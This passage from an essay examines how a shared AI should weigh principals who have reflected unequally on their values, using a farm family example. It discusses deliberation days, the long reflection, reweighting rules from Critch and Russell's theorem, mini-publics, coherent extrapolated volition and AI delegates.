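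Deliberation Day would provide a minimum at best. One day is far less than the months Ann had, and people with more education would probably get more out of it. But it shows that the trilemma is partly a matter of money. A government that wanted more weight in a shared system because its citizens had reflected could be asked to help pay for a day like this in the other countries.

### The long reflection

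Some philosophers have imagined waiting far longer. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, describes the *long reflection* as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which humanity works out what is ultimately of value before making any irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars. *Quotes about the long reflection*, a collection from the Effective Altruism Forum, includes this description and several interviews with the philosopher William MacAskill.

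MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then keep as many options open as it could. AI systems could supply arguments and even new moral experiences, but people would make the judgements themselves, at least until they had gradually handed some over to AI. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to just tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and do it.

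The main motive for the long reflection is fear of moral error, and much less fairness between principals. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, so people alive now are probably making mistakes of the same size. Even so, the long reflection would answer Bea's complaint by giving everyone time to think before anyone committed the whole future. MacAskill admits that the structure needs much more work, and it is easy to imagine an unequal version. If one group had better AI for the first thousand years, it might settle the terms of the debate before the others could follow it.

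The argument for such a long delay is that very little would be lost. Humanity or its descendants might survive for billions of years. Ten thousand years is 0.001% of one billion, which is equivalent to about seven hours of an 80-year life, and many people take longer than that to choose a career. Paul Christiano similarly guessed, when discussing how quickly humanity should settle space, that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the achievable value. At that rate, the loss would be 0.001% after 10,000 years and 0.1% after a million.

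Delay can matter much more for nearer decisions. If the family expects to run the farm for 40 years, waiting one year uses up 2.5% of that time, which is 25 million times Christiano's rate. Some losses also can't be made up later, because better housing next year won't help the pigs that live in the shed this winter. Christiano was much more concerned about destructive technologies that would need strong coordination long before anyone left the solar system.

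Waiting keeps options open only if nothing closes them in the meantime. Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering, makes this objection to people who would prevent extinction now and leave moral questions to later generations. He argues that if careful, open-minded people end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from events unexpectedly passing a point of no return. So a group that decides to wait has to work hard to protect its ability to decide later.

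### Principals who decline

Carl may never want to reflect with an AI, and he may have good reasons. For example, a religious community might believe it is wrong to reopen its basic commitments in conversation with a machine. If nobody can change the weights until everyone has reflected, Carl can block any change by refusing. But if the others punish him for refusing, they are forcing him to reflect.

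The natural reply is that equal means require a real offer, which Carl can turn down. Rawls compares people who are similarly motivated, so his principle doesn't guarantee equal influence to someone who doesn't want to use his chances. A capability is likewise a freedom that a person can have without exercising it. Fishkin says much the same about Deliberation Day. He holds that people who stay at home have chosen to, once everyone has been invited and the organisers have helped those who are ill, disabled or in need of childcare.

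For the offer to be real, Carl should be able to choose his own adviser, human or AI, and change his mind later. If Ann picks the adviser, he might reasonably suspect that she picked the one most likely to convert him.

But a right to decline protects Carl's freedom more than his weight. If the four relatives start with 0.25 each and Ann later gets 0.4, the others have to give up a total of 0.15. The family could put weight at stake only for those who accept the offer. Carl would then keep 0.25, and the other three would redistribute 0.75 among themselves. But anyone who expected to lose weight could also decline, which might leave Ann alone in the pool. If Carl's weight is at stake whatever he does, he could lose influence by refusing, which he may see as a penalty for his beliefs. Equal means remove only one objection to Ann's request. The family still has to decide how to treat refusals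 and whether reflection should earn weight at all.

### Stalling and the old weights

Someone who is content with the present terms can also accept the offer and never finish reflecting. In the earlier bargain over grazing and footpaths, only Ann stood to gain from a new deal, so delay would have lost her 3 points and Bea none. If new talks might also reduce Bea's weight to 0.39, Bea has a reason to stall by saying every month that she is nearly ready.

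Delaying a reweighting does not always benefit the person with fewer resources. Suppose Dora's weight is only 0.1 because nobody took her seriously when the family made the agreement, while Ann's is 0.4. Dora uses the AI at the public library, thinks hard about the farm and asks for a larger share. Ann can answer that the weights must not change until she has finished her own reflection. Until then the old weights stay in force, and they may be less fair than anything the family would agree on now.

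Fung objects to theories that make good deliberation wait for a far more equal society, since they offer no guidance to people who have to act before then. He suggests working with willing parties to offset the inequalities between them, for example by letting the weaker side set the agenda or make the first proposal. On the farm, this would remove much of the advantage Ann would get from making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

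Fung proposes that when others are unwilling to deliberate, people should assume good faith at first, try persuasion until it has clearly failed, and then apply pressure in proportion to how firmly the other side refuses. In 2001, students and workers occupied Harvard's administrative offices for 21 days to demand a living wage. The university said such disputes called for discussion. But its earlier committee on the subject had three administrators and five professors, with no students or hourly workers, and had found that Harvard paid its staff fairly. After the occupation, a new committee that included four students and three union members found that the university's practices fell short and recommended raising the minimum wage from $10.83 to $11.30 an hour.

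The case suggests that outside pressure can sometimes make a discussion fairer. It also shows how easily a party that controls the process can describe a delay or a closed committee as deliberation. Fung's principles would let Ann press Bea gradually, perhaps by asking a neighbour to mediate, but only after checking that Bea has really had the time and the adviser. Without that check, Ann could easily mistake Bea's exhaustion for stalling, especially if she is frustrated.

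### Deadlines and provisional terms

A deadline is the obvious way to prevent stalling, but its effect depends on what happens when it passes. If the old weights become permanent, Bea can secure them by doing nothing. If Ann's proposed weights take effect, Ann gains by delaying Bea's adviser or scheduling the deadline for lambing season. A better default is one that neither sister can count on to favor her, such as a decision by an arbitrator they have both accepted. The time limit should start only when Bea has the adviser and the childcare, and it should pause if she loses either.

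Some decisions can't wait even for a fair deadline. If the stream is poisoning a neighbour's well, the family has to act before anyone has finished reflecting. It can act on provisional terms, which lapse on a fixed date and don't count as a precedent in later talks. The terms should favour steps the family can undo. If it fences off one field for a year, saplings can grow, and the cattle can go back in if Bea later decides against woodland. Selling the breeding herd would be much harder to reverse.

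Provisional terms can still cause losses, and one side may bear them. If the fence stays up for a year, Bea loses grazing income, and if it doesn't go up, Ann loses a year of woodland. Once the talks are over, the sisters could compensate whoever bore the loss. That can make up for lost money but not for harm to the pigs. When a delay seriously harms someone outside the agreement, the case for waiting until every principal has had her turn is much weaker.

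## The case for a reweighting rule agreed in advance

Before either of them reflects, the sisters could write down a rule for when weights may change and by how much. Both would accept it without knowing whom it would favour. If Ann later asked for more weight, they would only have to check whether the rule gave it to her.

Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, which explains how a philanthropic funder divides its money, gives the example of friends who have each bought a lottery ticket. They might agree that whoever wins will spend some of the money on things the others want. Each has a selfish reason to agree, but only until the draw. In a similar argument, Coefficient Giving imagines people with different values choosing common principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they will have. They would probably want anyone who ended up with outsized resources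 to divide those resources among several worldviews.

Suppose each sister is equally likely to reflect first, and they consider a rule that gives whoever does so a weight of 0.6 and the other a weight of 0.4. Each sister's expected weight is 0.5. A cautious sister would reject this rule unless she thought that reflection would lead to better decisions for both of them. But if the sisters disagree about what will happen, they can both expect to gain from a rule that shifts the weights.

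### How disagreement moves the weights

Critch and Russell proved this in a theorem that they illustrate with a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Before it arrives, Alice can calculate what a policy is worth to her by multiplying the value of what she would get with each colour by the probability she gives that colour, then adding the results. Bob can do the same with his own probabilities. If no other policy would raise one person's total without lowering the other's, the policy maximises some weighted sum of the two totals.

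That sum has one part for each colour. The part for a red cake is

w₁ × P₁(red) × U₁ + w₂ × P₂(red) × U₂

where P₁ and P₂ are Alice's and Bob's probabilities. The robot can decide what to do with a red cake separately from what it would do with a green one, so it should choose the division that makes this part largest. In effect, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it then saw.

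With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30, or 270. Splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20, or 200, and giving it all to Bob scores 30. So Alice gets the cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. Both of them preferred this bet to an even split, by 27 to 20.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is always r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot compares 30r, 20 and 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. It splits the cake when r is between one-third and two-thirds. Above two-thirds, Alice always gets everything. At exactly two-thirds, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, and could choose between them based on the colour. But Bob would still never get more than half, so he could expect at most 20. The same holds with Alice and Bob swapped when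 r is one-third or less.

Over a longer period, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to everything observed so far. It also uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that person.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this with a simulated agent on a grid with two goals. The first principal wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed its moves always worked. The second wanted it to reach the other and believed each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successful moves, the second principal's weight relative to the first's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting level (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), and the agent changed course. In a world where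 moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal's weight fell to zero because that principal had given failure no chance, and nothing the agent saw later could restore it.

The researchers also simulated the losing principal's expected reward at each stage, and it dropped sharply when the agent turned away. Desai and colleagues note that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Likewise, both sisters could welcome a rule when they sign it, and one could want to break it as soon as it moved the weights against her.

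### A forecast about reflection

Critch and Russell don't apply their theorem to reflection, but people can disagree in advance about where reflection will lead. Suppose the sisters share their AI with ten neighbouring farms, and so far only Ann has used the adviser. Let V be the view that woodland has worth whether or not anyone uses it. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that most of the principals will move towards V once they have used the adviser, and Bea thinks the chance is 30%. The sisters now share their joint weight equally, but they agree to let the result change how they divide it.

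If most principals do move towards V, the new ratio is 0.8 to 0.3, giving Ann about 0.73 and Bea 0.27. Ann got the same share from the log-odds rule, but here it depends on a prediction that anyone can check. If most don't move, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.7, so Ann falls to 0.22 and Bea rises to 0.78. By her own forecast, Ann expects an average weight of 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.22, or about 0.63. Bea also expects about 0.63 by hers, so both would gladly agree to the rule.

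The rule is attractive because Ann takes a risk to get the extra weight and nobody has to judge how well she reflected. But winning her bet would only show that she can predict what the adviser does to people. She would win even if the adviser simply wore everyone down until they accepted V. She could also influence the result she bet on by campaigning for V among the neighbours.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, discusses a tempting misreading of such a result. Mathematically, the weights behave like probabilities that a principal's whole outlook, both her beliefs and her values, is correct. Critch calls this reading a bit unnatural because it ties what ought to be to what is. But someone weighing several outlooks this way might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question. If the neighbours come round to V, Ann may feel that she has been proved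 right about woodland, when she has only predicted her neighbours' views correctly.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem holds each principal's values fixed. If Ann wanted livestock when the sisters set up the AI and now wants woodland, an AI that followed the original policy exactly would keep pursuing livestock for her. She could have asked at the outset that it serve whatever values she held after reflecting. Her new values would then replace her old ones, but they wouldn't get more weight than the old ones had.

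The theorem also relies on observations, and no observation will show whether woodland has worth of its own. If the sisters give the same probability to everything the AI will see, their weights never change, however much they disagree about values.

Because the theorem assumes that the sisters have already adjusted to each other's beliefs, Bea should first ask why Ann is so confident about V. Ann has used the adviser, so her forecast is evidence, and Bea might raise her own from 30% to 70%. If most principals then moved towards V, the ratio would be 0.8 to 0.7, and Ann's weight would rise only to 0.53. If Bea raised her forecast to 80%, the same as Ann's, the weights wouldn't change.

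Critch suggests that a party who lacks information might give up some weight in exchange for it. Two companies might well make this trade. It is harder to defend on the farm, where Bea would be giving up weight for something Ann learned because she had more free time.

Under the theorem, principals lose weight for bad forecasts whatever the cause. Suppose the sisters make ten separate predictions, and each time Ann assigns 60% probability to the outcome that occurs and Bea assigns it 40%. Ann's weight is multiplied by 1.5 relative to Bea's each time, so equal weights become about 0.98 and 0.02. A good adviser could easily give Ann that much of an advantage. Both sisters could use the same forecasting tool, but if they simply adopted its forecasts, they would no longer disagree and their weights would not change. The theorem fits best when principals have had equal help and still disagree.

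It also leaves the starting weights open, since, as Critch points out, a policy that serves only one player is Pareto-optimal too. It doesn't account for what each player could get by refusing to cooperate, or for players who misreport their beliefs to gain influence. The sisters would have to settle all of this some other way.

### Whether a bet makes both sides better off

Some economists doubt that a deal is an improvement just because everyone prefers it. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) distinguish trades based on different tastes from trades based on conflicting beliefs. Two people who swap apples for bananas because they like different fruit both gain, but when two people bet on the price of oil, at least one of them has probably misjudged the odds.

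They propose a stricter test, which requires that everyone prefer the deal and that there be a single set of beliefs under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails because Alice does better with the bet than with an even split only if the probability of a red cake is above two-thirds, and Bob does better only if it is below one-third. The sisters' bet on V also fails. Their weights always add up to the same total, so at any probability they both accepted, one sister's expected gain would be the other's expected loss.

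People with different beliefs can still pass the test if they are sharing a risk. Gilboa and colleagues describe a computer scientist who is 90% sure that her company will succeed but won't risk $1 million of her own money. An investor thinks the chance is only 30%, but is willing to take the risk for half the profit. Both would still accept the deal if they agreed on 90%, so it doesn't depend on either of them being wrong. Similarly, if Bea has fewer savings than Ann, the sisters could agree that Bea's weight will rise in any year when the farm's income collapses, and that Ann's will rise in good years. They could both want this agreement even if they made the same forecast, but the agreement would have nothing to do with reflection.

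Another approach combines beliefs and values separately. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) develops a rule that averages everyone's probabilities, rescales their utilities to the same range, and adds those utilities up. For Alice and Bob, the average probability of a red cake is 50%. Half a cake is worth two-thirds of a whole one to each of them, so splitting the cake gives the larger sum. Under this rule, a good forecast can improve the group's decisions without giving the forecaster extra weight.

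Critch and Russell have a practical reason for allowing bets anyway. They worry that if two countries can't agree on a shared AI, each will build its own and race to make it more powerful. A bet that attracts both sides to a shared system might be worth having, even if one of them is mistaken about the odds. That reason is much weaker for the sisters, who already share an AI.

### Changing the weights by consent

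The sisters could use a simpler rule, under which weights change only if both agree. Nobody would need to measure reflection, and Bea's weight could never fall without her consent. But unfair weights would be as hard to change as fair ones. Dora, whose weight is only 0.1, could raise it only with the consent of the people who benefit from her low weight. Bea's consent also protects only the values she has when she gives it, as in the bargain over grazing and footpaths.

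In a large group, one person could block every change, so the principals might require a supermajority such as two-thirds. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), such requirements are meant to protect the existing arrangement from accidental majorities and to keep a group from voting it out and back in in a cycle.

The principals must also decide how they can change the voting rule. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) reports a result by the economists Barberà and Jackson on groups that use the same rule for ordinary decisions and for changing the rule. In such a group, if everyone's vote counts equally, simple majority is the only stable choice. A group could instead require a higher majority for changing the rules, but according to the paper, whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency decisions may be able to make that requirement ineffective.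 On the farm, Ann could leave the weights at 0.5 each and still get her way if she decided what the AI worked on each day. A rule that protects Bea's weight therefore also has to cover everyday control of the AI.

Some changes should win consent easily. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is about changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Roughly, the parties reduce the damage a failed negotiation would do but keep bargaining as if nothing had changed. Suppose the AI would shut down for the winter if the sisters' talks collapsed. They could agree that it will shut down for only a day, and that each will still make the same offers and demands. Neither would gain a bargaining advantage, and the pigs would still get fed. The hard part is making sure neither sister becomes more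 stubborn once she knows failure would do less harm.

### Reviews and late reopening

Scheduling reviews every few years would stop Ann from reopening the agreement just when she has finished reflecting and Bea is at her busiest. But long gaps between reviews could hurt Bea. Suppose the values in the grazing bargain are yearly, and Bea comes to share Ann's priorities a year after the early deal. The deal now gives her 2 points a year when a fresh bargain would give her 5. If the next review is a year away, she loses 3 points, and if it is four years away, she loses 12. Woodland takes decades to grow, though, and Ann would be foolish to plant trees she might have to clear after the next review. The sisters could review grazing every year and planting much less often.

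They could also give whoever reflects later the right to reopen the deal on the same terms as whoever reflected first. When Ann reopened the deal after reflecting, she started from an agreement to meet halfway on both issues. Bea would start from that same agreement, with comparable help and the same freedom to trade one issue for the other.

If Bea's concerns move to (8, 2), ordinary talks would leave her at 2. With the old halfway agreement as the fallback, she can get back to 5, and Ann also gets 5. If Bea's concerns move to (2, 8) instead, the deal is already worth 8 to each of them, and she has no reason to reopen it. When both outcomes are equally likely, each sister averages 6.5, the same as if they had waited until both had reflected, but they don't have to leave the farm idle in the meantime.

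Before either sister knows who will reflect first, if each is equally likely to, both can expect to average 6.5 with or without the right. Without it, the first to reflect gets 8 and the second averages 5. The right removes this gamble and most of the incentive to rush. Once Ann has an adviser and Bea doesn't, Ann can expect to be first, so she has much less reason to accept the right.

The same right could apply to the weights. If Ann's weight rises to 0.6 because she has met some standard of reflection, Bea should be able to meet the same standard later and return both weights to 0.5.

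A right to reopen makes Ann's position less secure, and some terms can't be restored. If Ann has sold the breeding herd, the halfway agreement may no longer be possible. The sisters could require compensation for irreversible steps and let the right expire a few years after Bea gets her adviser and childcare. Each sister should be able to use the right only once, or they might never finish negotiating.

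### Updating a spread of value systems

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposed a much broader advance agreement in 2026. The AI would assign probabilities to a wide range of value systems and revise those probabilities as moral evidence arrived, without having a final account of what is good. Millidge's examples of evidence include people's stated preferences, expressions of suffering, philosophical thought experiments and scientific studies of consciousness.

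The proposal uses the *maximum entropy* principle, which here means making the smallest change to the probabilities that fits the new evidence and otherwise staying as uncertain as before. Suppose the AI assigns 50% to the view that land is for people, 30% to a mixed view and 20% to V, and new evidence then supports raising V to 40%. The smallest change keeps the other two views in the same proportion, so they fall to 37.5% and 22.5%.

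While this went on, constraints would require the AI to leave the moral thinking to people and protect the conditions they needed for it. The AI would have to avoid irreversible steps where possible and require much stronger evidence for changes that are hard to reverse. It would also have to guarantee everyone basic rights and keep records so that people could undo a mistaken revision.

Under Millidge's proposal, people might need a guaranteed minimum of welfare or power, but the moral hypotheses they hold can fall to a tiny probability. On the farm, Bea could keep a guaranteed say even if the evidence went against her view. Ann could submit what she had learned as evidence for V, and the AI's aims might move towards woodland without Ann herself gaining any weight. This seems better than rewarding Ann for a successful forecast, because the evidence would at least bear on the question the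 sisters disagree about.

It is much less clear what should count as evidence. Ann's change of mind might show that she has noticed something important about woodland, or only that her adviser is persuasive. Millidge wants independent checks on where moral evidence comes from, and warns against treating correlated evidence as if it were independent. A shared adviser caused this problem for the log-odds rule. But Millidge admits that there is no clear line between helpful and harmful persuasion, and doesn't propose a specific way to draw one.

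The constraints also contain moral judgements, as Millidge accepts. The sisters would have to agree on those judgements, and on how much weight to give each kind of evidence, before they knew which view the evidence would favour. If they left these questions until Ann had reflected, they would be back to arguing about how much her reflection was worth.

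## The case for inferring what everyone would conclude

Ann's head start would matter much less if the AI could work out where Bea's thinking would lead. It could then serve the values that both sisters would hold after good reflection, even if Bea never found time to reflect.

The bargain over grazing and footpaths suggests what this could be worth. Ann's concerns had already reached (8, 2), and Bea's were equally likely to end up at (8, 2) or (2, 8). Judged by what each sister finally cared about, the early deal gave Ann 8 and Bea an average of 5. Suppose instead that the AI predicts Bea's later concerns and the sisters bargain as if it were right. If it predicts (8, 2), they meet halfway on both issues, and each gets 5 whichever concerns Bea ends up with. If it predicts (2, 8), Ann gets her way on grazing and Bea gets hers on footpaths. Ann then gets 8, and Bea gets 8 if the AI was right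 and 2 if it was wrong.

| Basis of the bargain | Ann's average | Bea's average |
|---|---|---|
| Bea's present values | 8 | 5 |
| Predictions that are right half the time | 6.5 | 5 |
| Predictions that are right 80% of the time | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Perfect predictions, or waiting for Bea | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Useless predictions don't harm Bea on average, but Ann loses 1.5 points for no benefit. Good predictions give Bea most of what she would gain by waiting, without the delay. The predictions could come from a random sample of people who reflect on everyone else's behalf, from a superintelligent AI, or from AI agents that represent particular people.

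### A random sample that thinks for everyone else

Sampling might help larger principals, though it is no use to two sisters. Suppose two countries share an AI. Most people in one country have had strong advisers for years, and hardly anyone in the other has. The second country could convene a mini-public of 500 randomly chosen citizens, give them advisers and several months, and treat their conclusions as an estimate of what the whole country would think with the same help. This would be far cheaper than Deliberation Day.

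Fishkin's Deliberative Polls do this on a smaller scale. In the 2011 Japanese pension poll, 69% of participants initially supported individual funds, which seemed sensible because the existing system relied on fewer and fewer workers to pay for each pensioner. A long weekend of balanced information and small-group discussion reduced support to 29%, as participants saw that they would bear the investment risk themselves. More of them came to favour a higher consumption tax to sustain the existing system, and according to Fishkin, the government's eventual solution followed the same logic.

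If Japan were a principal, an AI would have to choose between those two figures. The 69% is what the public wanted, and the 29% is an estimate of what it would have wanted after thinking about the issue.

### Mirror and filter

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that the second figure has no democratic authority. Mini-publics appeal to people because they seem to be both a *mirror* and a *filter*. Random selection makes the members resemble the population, and deliberation filters out uninformed or manipulated opinions. But deliberation does this by changing the members' minds, and they then no longer resemble the population. Fishkin himself has written that a Deliberative Poll leaves everyone outside it largely untouched, which Lafont considers the problem.

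If a defender stops claiming that the sample mirrors the public and argues instead that its conclusions are better, there is no good reason to insist on a random sample. The organisers could add foreign experts, or leave out people who are likely to be biased, as courts do when they select juries. The defender would also find it hard to explain why a country should hold elections, in which people vote without any filter.

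The defender could also say that citizens should trust the sample because its members are like them. Lafont agrees that the members are ordinary people who probably have no hidden agenda, but a citizen can't assume that they share her values. On a contested issue the sample will split, even though both sides have read the same material and talked for just as long, and she can't know which side she would have joined. She therefore can't promise to trust whichever side turns out to be larger, just as someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. If she reads the arguments to see whether they convince her, she is trusting her own judgement, not the sample's.

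Lafont therefore opposes giving mini-publics the power to decide. "Democracies are stuck with the people they have," she writes, and they have to persuade those people. She also gives a practical reason, in reply to the philosopher Philip Pettit. He has proposed that a commission, partly representative of the public, should oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians can't exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that in Europe most people have settled against the death penalty, so no politician could easily bring it back by stirring up anger. When a commission merely bypasses the public, the issue stays open to manipulation and backlash. If an AI adopted a mini-public's view of woodland without the agreement of the country's citizens, they would probably demand new talks at the first opportunity.

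She does support other uses. A minority could cite a mini-public as evidence that a representative group adopted the minority's view once properly informed, and so press the majority to reconsider. For the two countries, the sample's arguments would enter the second country's public debate, and the shared target would change only if public opinion did. That is slow, and it gives up most of what made the sample attractive as a remedy for unequal reflection.

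### Which majority to follow

Fishkin answers that individuals can keep believing what they like, but a government has to follow some majority, and it should follow the one that forms after people have thought about the issue. If a jury voted once before the trial and once after it, nobody would want the judge to use the first vote. He also denies that following the sample means following it blindly, because a well-run poll shows why people changed their minds.

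The jury comparison works well for the pension case, where people had misjudged how the plan would affect them. It is weaker for the woodland case, because people who disagree about a wood's worth may not be looking for the same answer.

The political theorist Robert Goodin looks for a middle ground between blind deference and working everything out for oneself. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain partly because he is the captain, but also because they can see that an orderly evacuation will save lives, so they use their own judgement in deciding to rely on his. Citizens can rely on a mini-public in the same way. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, many participants in a Deliberative Poll stopped opposing a president chosen by two-thirds of Parliament. They had realised that a direct election would probably produce a party politician, because only the political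 parties could run a nationwide campaign. Goodin thinks that someone who learned this from television could reasonably change her own view, but that nobody may demand this of a citizen who doesn't find the reasoning persuasive.

Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, responds by distinguishing several senses of "blind" deference. A person can defer blindly by knowing nothing about the issue, or by having no reason to choose one adviser over another. Lafont objects to deference by someone who has no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would make themselves if they had the relevant information. She calls this *politically blind*, and her example is a voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin. Such deference remains politically blind even when it is freely chosen. Citizens who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can withdraw the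 authorisation later.

Some mini-publics qualify under that definition. In Japan, support fell by 40 points from 69%, so at least 58% of the initial supporters must have stopped supporting the plan. A supporter who didn't take part therefore has some reason to think she would have changed her mind too, unless she knows of something that sets her apart, such as a taste for financial risk.

She would learn much less from other results. Suppose 40% of a sample favours woodland at the start and 55% does at the end. The majority has switched sides, but perhaps only 15 of the 60 percentage points on the other side changed their minds. Someone who started with Bea's view may have had only a one-in-four chance of changing her mind, so an AI that counted Bea as a supporter of woodland would probably be wrong. To infer what people would conclude, an AI needs to know who changed their minds and why,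 as well as the final percentage.

### How people outside the sample react

Researchers can test what people accept in practice, whatever they ought to accept. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2024) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each person then read about an imaginary decision that went against their own view. A third of the stories involved no mini-public, a third said a mini-public had recommended the decision, and the rest said a mini-public had sided with the reader and been overruled.

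Lafont worries about people whose view the mini-public rejected. On scales from 0 to 10, these people rated the process 0.96 points fairer than people who did not read about a mini-public, and were 0.58 points more willing to accept the outcome. When the decision overrode a mini-public that had agreed with them, people still rated the process 0.45 points fairer, but were no more willing to accept the outcome. Germann and colleagues found these benefits mainly among people with little trust in politicians.

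A referendum raised fairness ratings by 1.49 points and acceptance by 1.17 compared with a decision by parliament, even though the reader lost the vote. Both gains were larger than those from a mini-public. People seem to care more about having a say than about whether a sample has thought the matter through. The results may also be unusually favourable to mini-publics, since about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of their country's Citizens' Assembly. The stories were also about a tax-and-benefits policy, whereas nobody has much experience of a sample telling a whole country what the country would value.

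### Extrapolating everyone alike

The proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) would replace the sample with an estimate for every living person. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words without helping him. His *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity, under a series of conditions.

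People would have *known more*, as Fred would if he had looked inside the boxes. They would have *thought faster*, which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week of thought. They would also be *more the people they wished they were*. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect others, but in fact he hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

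These conditions cover the ways Ann might have changed: learning that the cattle foul the stream, noticing that her principles conflict with the pig shed, and coming to value a wood for itself. People would also have *grown up farther together*, so the AI has to model how they would influence one another, rather than what each would think after years alone. Two further conditions let people's wishes govern the procedure. The AI would ignore any desire a person wouldn't want it to count, and it could rewrite or replace the whole method if people would want that.

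Under this proposal, Ann's access to an adviser gives her no advantage. The AI would carry out the same extrapolation for both sisters, and Yudkowsky imagines it estimating what someone would think after a year of considering the question, or after fifty more years of growing up. A few months' head start is trivial by comparison. By the same principle, he thinks the people who build the system deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

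Her months with the adviser could still have an indirect effect, because the AI would have to start from Ann as she is now. The extrapolation should correct any factual errors she had picked up from the adviser, but if the adviser had changed what sort of person she wished to be, the AI might carry that influence through all fifty years.

### When the extrapolations disagree

Yudkowsky doesn't assume that everyone would end up agreeing. He describes three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. *Spread* means the AI can't predict where a person would end up. *Muddle* means a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as she is today. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance,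 she would first need long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

Where people's choices are still unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide. Where it can predict their wishes and the wishes conflict, it should consider how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people hold it. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

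On the farm, an 80% chance that Bea would come to love the wood would be enough reason for the AI not to fell it, but not enough for the AI to plough up her pasture and plant trees.

This seems a sensible way to use uncertain guesses about other people's values, but two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that the AI perhaps shouldn't start with them. A rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove by compromise, so it might preserve the programmers' early mistakes. He kept another safeguard, under which an AI facing too much spread and muddle should stop and call a programmer rather than guess.

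Treating everyone equally at the start doesn't guarantee them equal weight in the outcome. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because that would replace everyone else's judgement with the programmers'. At most, he allows a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off, but couldn't change the outcome. Some researchers also doubt that people have much to converge on. In their lecture notes, *Alignment*, Moore and Gottlieb contrast CEV with work by Leibo and colleagues (2024), who deny that human ethics rests on a shared core.

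### Agents that deliberate for people

Nobody can build the AI that Yudkowsky described, which might have needed a complete readout of each person's brain. An *AI delegate*, a much more modest device, speaks or votes for one person using a model of her views, usually based on an interview.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. Each user's agent interviews her and keeps notes. At intervals she sets, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion in her name. Agents can also propose joint statements. Every agent ranks the proposals, and a voting rule picks the winner from the rankings. The user can edit or withdraw anything her agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result. When the researchers wrote their paper, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions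 across 140 discussions.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran a more controlled test, mostly at Google DeepMind. They asked 746 people in the United States to help divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. On privacy, for instance, one priority was limiting government surveillance. Each participant went through three processes. In one, she argued her own case in a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed her and then argued on her behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the policy.

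Participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part in person, 6.9 for having a delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. On a fuller questionnaire, delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in fairness. Most people liked speaking for themselves best, but they didn't find it much fairer than having a delegate.

Participants generally agreed that their delegates had represented them accurately. Anthis and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Gudiño and colleagues, in which AI representatives predicted people's policy choices better than their political orientation did. These results are encouraging, but they concern views that people already hold. Bea needs a prediction of what she would think after months of reflection, which is harder to make.

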